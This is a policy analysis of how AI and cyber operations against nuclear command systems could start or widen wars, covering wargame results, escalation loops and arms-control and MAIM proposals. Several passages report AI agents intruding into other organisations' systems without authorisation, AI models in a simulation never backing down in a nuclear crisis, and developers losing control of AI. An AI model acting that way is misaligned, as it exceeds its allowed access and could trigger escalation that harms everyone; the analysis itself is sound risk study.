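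Saalman suggests that China, India and the United States start by comparing what AI does in particular systems, such as guiding a missile or predicting when a part will fail. More information is available about these functions than about official policy, and states have not agreed on what "human control" means. The comparison could show which functions need the strictest tests, though it would not reveal whether a model contains behavior that someone planted.

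## How an attack on a command system could start or widen a war

If an attack on a command system ever leads to war, it will probably do so by changing what leaders believe, not by letting a hacker launch a missile. The argument that AI adds to this danger has five premises:

1. A state gains from being able to disable its rival's command system.
2. AI makes that ability more credible.
3. The rival cannot tell spying from preparation for an attack.
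4. The rival responds by launching on warning, delegating authority to use nuclear weapons, or striking early.
5. War in a crisis therefore becomes more likely.

In this version, the danger comes from the victim's fear. War could also start because the attacker is overconfident, and the experimental evidence for that is stronger.

### What a state could gain

In a conventional war, attacking a command system helps because an army that has lost its radars or its orders fights badly. Against a nuclear-armed rival, a state might hope for damage limitation, which means destroying as many of the rival's nuclear weapons as it can before they are launched (a counterforce attack) and trying to shoot down the rest. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, notes that the United States openly says it would try to limit damage in a nuclear war.

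Hacking could help an attacker by revealing where mobile missiles are or delaying the order to fire them. But Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks a "kill switch" that permanently shut down a nuclear command system is fanciful, because the victim would find other ways to send orders if it had time. At best, the attacker would have a "pause button" that would probably delay some forces longer than others.

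Temporarily disabling a rival's command system achieves little by itself. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) points out that a blinded adversary would eventually see again and would meanwhile hurry to restore its ability to launch. An attacker would therefore want to destroy the rival's weapons before it recovered. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents about a secret American programme, CANOPY WING, that apparently had this purpose. The documents describe blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines. The details are sketchy and come from a hostile intelligence service, but they fit other American plans of the period.

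More recent evidence also suggests that states want this kind of access. According to the Cato Institute, a US think tank, the United States tried to hold back North Korea's weapons programme by targeting the command and guidance systems used in missile tests.

A successful attack could also hurt the attacker, because the links that carry launch orders also carry orders to hold fire. Leaders who have lost contact with their forces may be unable to stop a war they want to end. Disabling a nuclear command system makes sense mainly for a state that intends to destroy its rival's weapons within hours and believes it can.

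### A weapon that its owner cannot show

A state can display its nuclear weapons without making them much less effective, because there is no reliable defence against them. The Soviet Union, for example, paraded missiles through Red Square in front of foreign military attachés. But secret access to a rival's command system generally cannot deter the rival, because the rival does not know about it. If the state threatens to use that access, a vague threat sounds like a bluff, and a threat detailed enough to be believed reveals what the rival needs to repair. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem.

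Secrecy also makes a crisis more dangerous. Suppose states A and B both claim an island. Winning it is worth 10 to A, and suffering a nuclear strike would be a loss of 100. If B has a 90% chance of being able to retaliate, A's expected loss from going to war is 90, so A should back down. But if A has secretly cut that chance to 5%, its expected loss is only 5, and it can stand firm. B still thinks the chance is 90% and expects A to back down, so neither state does. If A reveals its advantage to make B yield, B repairs the flaw in its command system, which restores the 90% chance.

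The outcome also depends on what the victim notices. Gartzke and Lindsay distinguish these cases:

| What the victim notices | No one has broken in | The rival has broken in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War is likelier, because only the attacker knows that the balance has changed |
| A break-in it cannot repair | The rival can bluff, or the victim may use its weapons for fear of losing them | The rival can demand concessions, or the victim may use its weapons for fear of losing them |
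| A break-in it repairs, or believes it has repaired | Mistrust grows | Mistrust grows |

Most warnings about cyberattacks concern the middle row, but Gartzke and Lindsay think an undetected break-in is more dangerous because the victim doesn't know about a weakness that might otherwise persuade it to compromise. They expect the most risk between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, because the strong state is more likely to get in unnoticed. They also consider the United States and China a dangerous pair.

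AI agents like those in AISI's tests could make this kind of access available sooner and to more states by shortening the preparation for an attack. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), an article on a possible crisis between the United States and China, cites investigators of the 2015 cyberattack that cut off power in parts of Ukraine. They concluded that the hackers' greatest strength was patient reconnaissance rather than their tools.

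AI might also weaken the commitment problem. A state with a dozen ways into a network could reveal one and keep the other eleven secret. Its rival would have to judge whether those eleven existed, without an easy way to check.

None of this shows that AI can get into a nuclear command post. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, which analyses nuclear forces as networks, describes command posts as the most difficult targets. An attacker would need to physically access fibre-optic cables on the defender's territory or intercept encrypted radio or satellite links.

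A country may react to a rival's ability to attack its command system even if that ability doesn't exist. Acton argues that fear of being disarmed can cause escalation whether or not it is justified. He cites two Chinese scholars who found that analysts in China are acutely aware that hackers might get into the country's nuclear command system. Russian experts disagree about the danger. Three think their country's system is too isolated to hack, while another calls cyber weapons "probably the most dangerous development" among non-nuclear threats. AI's success against simulated company networks could strengthen such fears long before anyone knew whether it could defeat a real nuclear command system.

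### What a fault or an intruder tells a leader

A leader who learns of a fault or an intruder has to judge whether an attack is coming. Suppose a warning link has a 50% chance of failing if a rival is preparing an attack, and a 5% chance otherwise, because equipment sometimes breaks. Before the link failed, the leader thought an attack was 1% likely.

Out of 10,000 such situations, the rival would be preparing an attack in 100, and the link would fail in 50 of those. In the other 9,900 the link would fail 495 times. Only 50 of the 545 failures would therefore come before an attack, or 9%. A leader who had already thought an attack 10% likely should reach a very different conclusion:

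| Belief before any failure | After one failure | After a second, independent failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |

A broken link that would be a nuisance in peacetime is a reason for alarm in a crisis. The last column applies only if the two failures have separate causes. If one faulty power supply disabled both links, the second failure should hardly change the leader's mind, but it takes time to discover that the failures share a cause.

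An intruder is harder to interpret than a broken link, because a spy may look like a saboteur. One clue is a burst of communication between planted software and its owner. This might mean an attack is near, as *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* explains, but it could also be routine spying. Spying can also turn into sabotage, as some evidence suggests happened before the 2015 blackout in Ukraine.

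A well-informed leader should be calmer about finding an intruder because spies are hard to tell from saboteurs. If spying is common, finding an intruder is only weak evidence that an attack is coming. Suppose defenders would find an intruder 90% of the time if the rival were preparing an attack, and 60% of the time if it were only spying as usual. A leader who thought an attack 10% likely should then raise the estimate to only about 14% after finding an intruder. Defenders also search harder in a crisis, so they will find more intruders even if the rival has done nothing new.

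Leaders may not reason this way. Acton expects a frightened state to interpret ambiguous signs in the worst light. Operators may also prefer to blame a hacker for a malfunction rather than take the blame themselves. A false report of incoming missiles is exposed when none arrive, but no such event ends the suspicion of a cyberattack, so a state can go on fearing hidden software in its command system for weeks.

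### Satellites with two jobs

An attacker may also hit a nuclear command system while aiming at something else, because nuclear and conventional forces can share sensors, satellites or links. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), Acton argues that this sharing, known as entanglement, could turn non-nuclear strikes between the United States and either China or Russia into an unintended nuclear war.

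Until the mid-1980s, the American satellites that detect missile launches served only to warn of nuclear attack, Acton writes in a passage quoted by The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*. They now also help missile defences find conventional missiles. An enemy that was losing a conventional war might attack the satellites so that its own conventional missiles could get through. Washington could conclude that the enemy was disabling them to prepare for a nuclear strike. The United States still has command aircraft and low-frequency transmitters on land, so the article exaggerates when it claims that satellites have become virtually the only means of nuclear command.

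The first Trump administration explicitly threatened nuclear retaliation for attacks on nuclear command-and-control satellites, according to Defense One's *Nuclear Command-and-Control Satellites Should Be Off Limits* (2021). The threat may deter a deliberate attack. It is less useful against an enemy that doesn't realise which satellites matter for nuclear forces, and it could commit a president to respond to an attack that wasn't meant to affect those forces. Even a satellite moving close to another could cause alarm.

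Commercial satellites increase the risk that an attacker will disrupt nuclear command by accident. *Hybridizing nuclear command, control and communications systems puts space infrastructure at risk*, from the Global Network Against Weapons and Nuclear Power in Space, reports that parts of India's command structure use data from commercial airport radars and civilian imaging satellites. Large commercial constellations are attractive as a backup because losing a few satellites leaves many others working. But the same company may serve farmers, infantry and a nuclear command post, and an attacker who wants to cut off the infantry may not know about the command post. Even an experienced attacker can hit customers it had no reason to target, as happened when the Viasat attack disconnected wind turbines in Germany.

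Separating the networks would still leave some dangers. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that a separate, highly centralised nuclear network could tempt a rival to attack it deliberately, because the rival would know what it was hitting and could expect a large effect. Sharing many small links would make a deliberate attack less attractive but an accident more likely. A network that is both separate and spread over many links would be the most resilient, but also the most expensive and least efficient.

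### From alarm to action

A state that fears for its command system can take steps short of attacking. It can put its forces on alert or plan to launch on warning, which means firing when its sensors report incoming missiles but before any have landed. It can also give lower-ranking commanders authority to use nuclear weapons if they lose contact with their leaders (predelegation). Acton adds that a state might remove the electronic locks on its weapons for fear that a hacker could keep them locked. In terms of the always/never requirement, these steps help ensure that weapons can always be used when ordered, but weaken the safeguards meant to ensure that they are never used by accident or without authorization. For example, an officer with the authority to fire might mistake a local power cut for the destruction of the capital.

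Striking first is harder to justify, even for a leader who thinks an attack is more likely than not. Suppose that waiting leads to no harm if no attack comes and 100 units of harm if one does. Striking first leads to 80 units in either case, because the rival's surviving weapons hit back. If the chance of an attack is 53%, as in the table above, waiting leads to 53 units of harm on average, which is clearly better than 80.

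The answer changes if the leader expects to suffer much less by striking first. A state that believes it can disable its rival's command system might put the harm it would suffer from striking first at 30, and would then strike at any probability above 30%. On these numbers, a state with a secret way into its rival's system is more tempted to attack than one that fears an attack on its own.

### A wargame with 580 players

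A series of wargames produced the same pattern. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) divided 580 players into 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour took over a border region. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces, and teams heard that it was considering a nuclear first strike.

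The researchers randomly gave teams one of four briefings. Some teams had an exploit, a secret means of cutting off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Some learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. Others had both problems to consider, or neither. The results were as follows:

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
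|---|---|---|
| An exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| An exploit and a vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, nine of 97 teams did, and all nine had an exploit. If the exploit had made no difference, the chance that all nine would have had one would be well under 1%. The other differences are less certain. With about 29 teams in each group, chance could easily explain both the gap in alerts during the first crisis and the gap between 21% and 11%.

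The exploit seems to have made players bolder. Of the 43 teams whose written plans for the second crisis included a counterforce attack, 39 also included a cyberattack on the neighbour's nuclear command system. More than 30% of the teams that had no exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability, although the briefings described both in almost the same words, including how uncertain their effects were.

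Fear had a different effect from the one the five-premise argument predicts. Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60% in the first crisis and 48% in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some explained that they doubted their weapons would work. No team cited fear for its command system in its plan as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

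But Schneider and colleagues found that many teams compensated for the vulnerability by delegating launch authority in advance or turning to automatic launch. One team told its commanders to respond to a successful attack on its command system with nuclear weapons, even if no nuclear attack had occurred. A false alarm could therefore have started a nuclear war even though the team had never wanted to strike first.

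The percentages are not forecasts, because the researchers deliberately described an extremely powerful exploit. They say one like it is unlikely to exist unless a state has a highly centralised command system with very few backups. Teams also had no live opponent, so overconfident teams never faced a response. They learned of their own vulnerability from an intelligence report, not by seeing their systems fail during an invasion. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the temptation to use an exploit than about how leaders would behave if they discovered an attack in progress.

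### Reasons to expect restraint

Missile submarines are the main reason to doubt that a cyberattack could make a nuclear war winnable. They let a state retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is called a second-strike capability. In the example above, the rival's submarines keep the loss from striking first near 80, and a state's own submarines make waiting safer.

Submarines still need to receive an order unless their crews already have authority to act. They also have to stay hidden. Shanahan warns that AI able to reliably track submarines and mobile missiles would undermine confidence in retaliation, especially if combined with automated decisions. States with only a few land-based missiles already have less protection than the United States or Russia.

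Leaders have also been cautious so far. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* reports that studies of past cyber operations, surveys and simulations find little sign that hacking makes conflicts more violent. But it notes that the United States and China have not had a military crisis since both developed these capabilities in the mid-2000s. Behaviour in ordinary disputes may be a poor guide to such a crisis. In the wargame, 45% of the teams with only an exploit used it in the first crisis and 82% in the second. Teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability were about half as likely to use the exploit at first, but 92% used it once the neighbour had invaded.

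Uncertainty could also deter an attack, since an exploit may fail and a failed attack would reveal the exploit. This is a sound reason for caution, but the players largely ignored it. AI could make leaders even more confident by letting them rehearse an attack. A model that broke into a copy of the rival's network in 12 out of 12 attempts would impress a cabinet, but the copy would include only what spies had learned about the real network.

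War in a crisis probably becomes more likely, but nobody can say by how much. Gartzke and Lindsay describe the risk of nuclear war as minuscule and the increase from cyber operations as slight. If the chance that a crisis ends in nuclear war doubled from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the historical record would be far too short to show it. A conventional war that starts or spreads because one side overestimated its cyber weapons seems much more likely than a nuclear one.

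### Machines that react to each other

Automated systems could make a crisis worse before any person has made a decision. Suppose a defensive AI agent in state A detects a scan and disconnects several military networks. State B's warning software classifies the sudden drop in network traffic as preparation for an attack and recommends a higher alert. A's sensors detect the higher alert, and A's software responds.

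Such a loop escalates if each response is stronger than the one before, and dies down if each is weaker. If each response takes ten seconds, the systems can exchange 30 of them in the five minutes that an officer might need to understand the problem. If every response is 10% stronger than the last, the final one will be about 17 times as strong as the original trigger. If every response is 10% weaker, the final one will be about 4% as strong. A similar condition separates stable arms races from runaway ones in Richardson's equations, but here neither side would know its rival's settings.

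No one has observed a loop like this between two militaries. Shanahan worries about interacting AI models because they can behave in ways that nobody programmed, and testing each model separately might not reveal this. The danger is greater for networks and conventional alerts than for nuclear launch, which still requires people. But those people would start deliberating with forces already on alert and some links down.

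*The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) describes how a human pause kept a false alarm from reaching a Soviet officer's superiors in 1983. A warning system reported five American missiles because its satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a malfunction. Nazir and Imtiaz think that a Soviet strike would have been almost certain if he had reported an attack, but that is speculation, because his superiors would still have had to believe the report.

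Nazir and Imtiaz also describe a 2026 simulation in which three AI models played national leaders in a nuclear crisis and never chose to back down under acute pressure. This is a good reason to keep such models away from decisions about war. Nazir and Imtiaz claim the simulation proves that AI systems have no restraint about nuclear weapons, but three models in one set of scenarios cannot establish that for all AI. They favour a design called "default-to-delay", in which a warning system slows down when it receives strange data, instead of raising the alarm faster. An attacker could exploit this by sending strange data to gain time, so the delay would have to be short or leave other warning channels running.

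### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In 2026, AI agents run by US companies entered other organisations' computer systems without authorisation, including an Australian government portal. Australia is a US ally, and the two countries were not in a crisis. China would see a similar intrusion differently during a confrontation over Taiwan, particularly if the agent had entered a telephone network that also carried military messages.

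Chinese investigators might correctly trace the agent to an American data centre. The US government would reply that a company had lost control of its software. That could be true, but the government would say the same if it had ordered the intrusion, so the denial alone should not change anyone's estimate of whether it did. The denial would be even less convincing if the company also supplied AI to the Pentagon.

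Before such agents existed, Acton identified a similar danger, that one state in a confrontation may blame the other for a third party's operation. Gartzke and Lindsay expect attribution to be fairly easy in a crisis because there are few plausible suspects. But the short list can mislead investigators when the attacker is a stray agent. If they consider only the rival government, they will find evidence that points to its country and may look no further.

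The company could help by quickly stopping the agent and handing over records of its instructions. But a wary government might suspect the records were forged, and the company might not want to reveal how its model works. The records would be most convincing if the company reported the intrusion before the victim found it.

If such accidents became common, each one would be less alarming. Suppose stray agents raised the chance of a warning link failing when no attack was coming from 5% to 25%. After a failure, a leader who had thought an attack 10% likely would raise that estimate to 18%, rather than 53%. But the leader would also be slower to recognise a real attack. A government that wanted to break into a rival's command system could also pass off its own agent as a company's mistake.

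## Whether rivals can limit the race or rule out attacks on command systems

Rival states that distrust each other can still reduce these dangers by agreement if each can tell whether the other is complying. They could limit what AI may do in war, promise not to break into each other's nuclear command systems, or limit the development of AI itself. An agreement is of little use unless it includes the states that matter, forbids something a state might otherwise do, and lets each side detect a breach early enough to respond. So far, the rivals have accepted only promises that forbid little or that nobody can check.

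### Human control of nuclear weapons

On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan welcomes this nonbinding consensus as an important beginning. Both countries gave up little by agreeing to it, since neither is known to have planned to let AI order a launch. The commitment also doesn't cover the warnings a leader relies on, so a president could order a launch because an AI model misclassified a test flight as an attack and still be in compliance.

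France, Britain and the United States had gone further in a 2022 United Nations paper, promising human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Shanahan points out that the paper doesn't mention AI. A draft of the US State Department's declaration on military AI had similar wording, but the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Russia appears to have made no equivalent promise.

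If a state broke a promise not to let software launch missiles, outsiders would almost certainly not notice, because no state lets a rival inspect its launch procedures. States may keep the promise anyway, since a leader who lets software launch missiles gives up their own power to decide. The exception is a government that expects an attack to kill its leaders within minutes, a fear that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. The promise is therefore more likely to last if leaders are confident that their command systems would survive an attack.

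Donald Trump and Xi discussed a broader limit when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said, more narrowly, that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. Under the narrower version, a drone could choose and attack a single truck by itself.

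Even the broader version may not forbid much. An officer who spends one minute approving a software-generated list of 300 targets is "involved" in all 300 decisions, though each gets an average of only a fifth of a second. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

It is also unclear what China accepted. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) China's state news agency quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should ensure "AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi's quoted remark is compatible with Bessent's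 account but doesn't mention weapons. Because the agreement was spoken and only one side has described it, the other side could easily deny breaking it.

### UN votes and the summit in Spain

Most countries want firmer rules than these. In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, in which every member state can vote, passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. It also passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted both in December.

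The United States and Russia voted against both resolutions, although the United States had supported the autonomous weapons resolution a year earlier, under Biden. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so the large majorities put pressure on the main military powers but do not restrain them.

Support has also weakened at the international summits on military AI that began in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed the document from the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles. The United States and China did not sign. The principles were mild, affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraging testing, training and clear chains of command.

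China backed multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN in a joint statement with the Netherlands, according to the Egyptian news outlet Elbalad. But its refusal to sign in Spain suggests that it prefers to support rules in general while avoiding particular ones. The United States under Trump rejects even the general principle. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said that he and Xi both want regulations.

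### A promise to stay out of nuclear command systems

A different kind of agreement would protect nuclear command systems from computer attack, whether or not the attacker used AI. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, suggested in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014) that the United States, Russia and China agree not to intrude into each other's nuclear command systems. Acton has proposed that states unilaterally refrain from such operations and develop shared norms against them. No two nuclear rivals appear to have publicly made such an agreement.

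The main difficulty is spying. If the pledge banned only disruption, a state that found an intruder could not show that its rival had broken the pledge, since the intruder might only be spying. Under a ban on all entry, any intruder would be evidence of a breach, but each state would have to give up a source of information about whether its rival was preparing a nuclear attack. Intelligence agencies would resist that, with some reason, since the same information can reassure a government that no attack is coming.

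A ban on entry would also be easier to enforce against slow intruders than fast ones. Suppose a defender has a 20% chance each year of finding a hidden intruder. If the intruder needs five years inside to prepare for a war, the defender has a 67% chance of finding it. If AI cuts that time to three months, the chance falls to about 5%. The intruder could then obey the ban for years and break it at the start of a crisis.

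States would also have to agree on which systems the pledge covers. Because nuclear and conventional forces share some systems, an attacker may not know that a communications link has a nuclear role. A published list of protected systems would solve this but would also help a rival find them. Naming broad categories, such as missile-warning satellites, would reveal less but leave more room for disagreement about what is covered.

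India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992. Neither is known to have attacked a listed site, even during a war in 1999 and four days of fighting in May 2025. But listing a communications network would give away more than listing a reactor, which satellites can already see. An attack on a network would also be easier to miss than the bombing of a reactor.

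The closest precedent for computers is the 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain, and it is less encouraging. The security company FireEye recorded a sharp fall in Chinese break-ins, though the fall had begun a year before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. This was a hard test of such a promise, because China had much to gain from stolen designs and spies could break the promise in secret.

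Access to a rival's nuclear command system may be less tempting because disrupting the system is of little use to a state that doesn't also mean to destroy the rival's weapons. A state that stays out also has some hope that its rival will do the same. These reasons are strongest for two countries that could each devastate the other whatever happened to their computers, such as the United States and Russia. They are weaker for the United States against North Korea, since disabling a small arsenal might seem possible. In the wargame that Schneider and colleagues ran, most teams with a secret way into their neighbour's system used it once the neighbour had invaded, so a pledge to stay out would be hardest to keep during a war, when it would matter most.

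Even an unverifiable pledge might help. It would give officials a reason to refuse a risky operation or refer it to the president, and it would make accidental intrusions easier to discuss. The United States and the Soviet Union took a smaller step in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any interference with their warning systems that might lead to nuclear war. This duty requires no inspections, and both sides benefit if the problem turns out to be only a malfunction.

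### Chips, data centres and training

Limits on development could prevent dangerous AI systems from being built, but they are harder to verify than limits on missiles. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain how inspectors enforced a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted. Experts on both sides could repeat the measurement and get the same answer. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, write that no comparable test exists for the harm an AI system might do.

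That is true of finished software. Building the largest models, however, still requires physical equipment that inspectors could count. The amount of computing that goes into training a model is

number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × time

Take a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and suppose that training uses 40% of its capacity. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts. The table shows how long different numbers of chips would take to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level above which Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report a model:

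| Chips | Electricity needed | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 7.9 years |

A limit on very large training runs is realistic as long as inspectors can find medium-sized training sites. A foreign intelligence service would probably find the largest site, since it uses as much power as a small city. The smallest could fit in an ordinary warehouse but would train too slowly to be useful. Because only a few companies make the most advanced chips, inspectors could start at the chip factories by recording each chip's serial number, then later check that a sample of the chips are where their owners say they are.

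Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing, because the same data centre can train a model or answer customers' questions. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of the training. An inspector would rerun a short stretch of that record and check the result against the fingerprint. A mismatch would mean the developer had been training something other than the model it declared. The inspector would need access to valuable secrets, so the two countries would have to run the check on computers that both trusted. No arms agreement has yet used the method.

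Two trends are making these checks harder. Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds every year, after two years the site with 1,000 chips could train a model as good as today's 10²⁶-operation model in under 11 months. The limit would have to fall too, and would eventually cover ordinary businesses. China is also making more of its own chips. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. The restrictions may slow China down, but they also give it another reason to build factories whose output foreigners cannot count.

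None of these methods can verify the software in weapons. An army can adapt an existing model with a small fraction of the computing used to train it, and an inspector who approves a drone cannot know what its owner will install afterwards. Researchers are trying to predict what a model will do from its internal numbers, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the techniques are not yet reliable enough to convince experts in general, let alone a hostile government. States could instead limit physical features, such as how far an autonomous weapon can fly or how long it can search for targets. That would reduce the harm from a bad decision without requiring anyone to inspect the software.

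Fujimoto and Benz also suggest that it may be too early for a treaty, since companies lead the development of AI and the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. They see more promise in confidence-building measures, in which rivals share information without accepting limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, similarly recommends small steps and doubts that an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy would suit AI. Even nuclear arms control is in trouble. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, which also ended a promise not to interfere with the satellites that each side used to check on the other.

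### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have taken a small first step of this kind. Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led a first round of talks on AI in the United States in September 2026, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports. At their summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the term is "super intelligence" in one and "AI" in the other.

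Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, he has also mentioned rules for responding to AI agents that nobody can control and ways to keep cyber and biological weapons from non-state groups. Both governments have an interest in these subjects, and neither would have to give up a weapon to cooperate on them. But better testing methods also help a country build better weapons, so each side has a reason to share only what the other probably already knows.

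The second round was due by November, and United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed it for November 27. It is unclear whether it took place, and no results appear to have been published by early December. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Shenzhen summit produced no major breakthrough, though China said it produced a promise of more cooperation on AI.

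The incident channel would let Washington report a stray AI agent from an American company before Chinese investigators found it. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks unauthorised access by an agent is a likely reason for an alert. He adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant an alert.

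Neither government has said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, whom VOA also quotes, says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. That would require people on duty at all hours who understand both AI and nuclear forces. The channel needs to work before a crisis, because a record of honest reports about small incidents would make a report about a large one more credible.

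Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the current US-China relationship may not allow much more than the September results. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to think it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If rivals cannot agree on limits, each might hold the other back by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it. The threatened state would first spy on the project, then secretly sabotage it, for instance by corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Because each side would expect this response, neither would try to build such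 an AI. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes the situation between the major powers.

MAIM's main attraction is that it needs no treaty, inspectors or trust. Rivals could learn about a project because companies have struggled to keep spies out, and they could sabotage it because data centres are large, hard to move and dependent on outside power. Rivals would also want to stop a project whose developer might lose control of its AI, since that could harm everyone.

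Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is less like nuclear deterrence than its name implies. A state that retaliates after a nuclear strike is responding to an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, it would have to act before any attack, based on its judgement of what a training run might produce. Suppose that one in 20 large projects is a bid for dominance, and that spies correctly identify 80% of those but also wrongly suspect 10% of ordinary projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 40 dangerous ones and 95 ordinary ones. If the state sabotaged every flagged project, about 70% of its targets would be ordinary.

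The two sides would also need a shared understanding of what is forbidden. AI improves in many small steps, so the threatened state could keep waiting until it was too late, or attack over a step that its rival considered normal. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr question whether such threats could keep the peace. Governments could reduce the confusion by announcing what they would attack, but a rival would then know how far it could safely go.

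Hidden projects also make sabotage less effective. If sabotage delays a state's main project by six months but a secret second project is only three months behind, the attacker gains only three months and makes an enemy of that state. The threat of sabotage also encourages states to hide and spread out their computers, which makes later inspections harder. Past attacks on nuclear programmes had mixed results. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium. Syria did not rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. Stuxnet wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on to enrich far more uranium. An AI model with backup copies would be easier to restore than a reactor or centrifuges.

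The most serious objection to MAIM is the risk of escalation, particularly where command systems are involved. A data centre that trains a company's models may also run planning software for the armed forces, so an attack meant to stop the training could disable the planning software too. Investigators who found an intruder there would have trouble telling whether the aim was to sabotage AI research or to start a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that states build data centres away from cities and make clear which actions lead to which responses. Keeping military command software out of those data centres would also help. Still, a state that relies on MAIM has to keep breaking into its rival's most sensitive networks in peacetime, which would make its promise to stay out of nuclear command systems much harder to believe.

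Sabotage may be useful as a last resort against a project that clearly threatens everyone, but using it routinely to manage competition would probably cause the kind of crisis that limits on AI are supposed to prevent.

### Whether restraint rewards cheating

Opponents argue that limits bind only the honest side. American companies publish their results, journalists write about their data centres, and Congress debates the defence budget in public, whereas China's government can order secrecy. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme grew after a treaty banned it, although the United States had given up its own. Bessent makes a similar argument about AI when he calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

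How much a cheater gains depends on what the agreement forbids. A state that secretly let software launch its nuclear weapons would mostly endanger itself, because a false alarm could then start a war that its leaders didn't want. The honest side would also be in more danger, but automating its own missiles would not make it safer. Human control of nuclear launch is therefore worth keeping even if rivals give it up.

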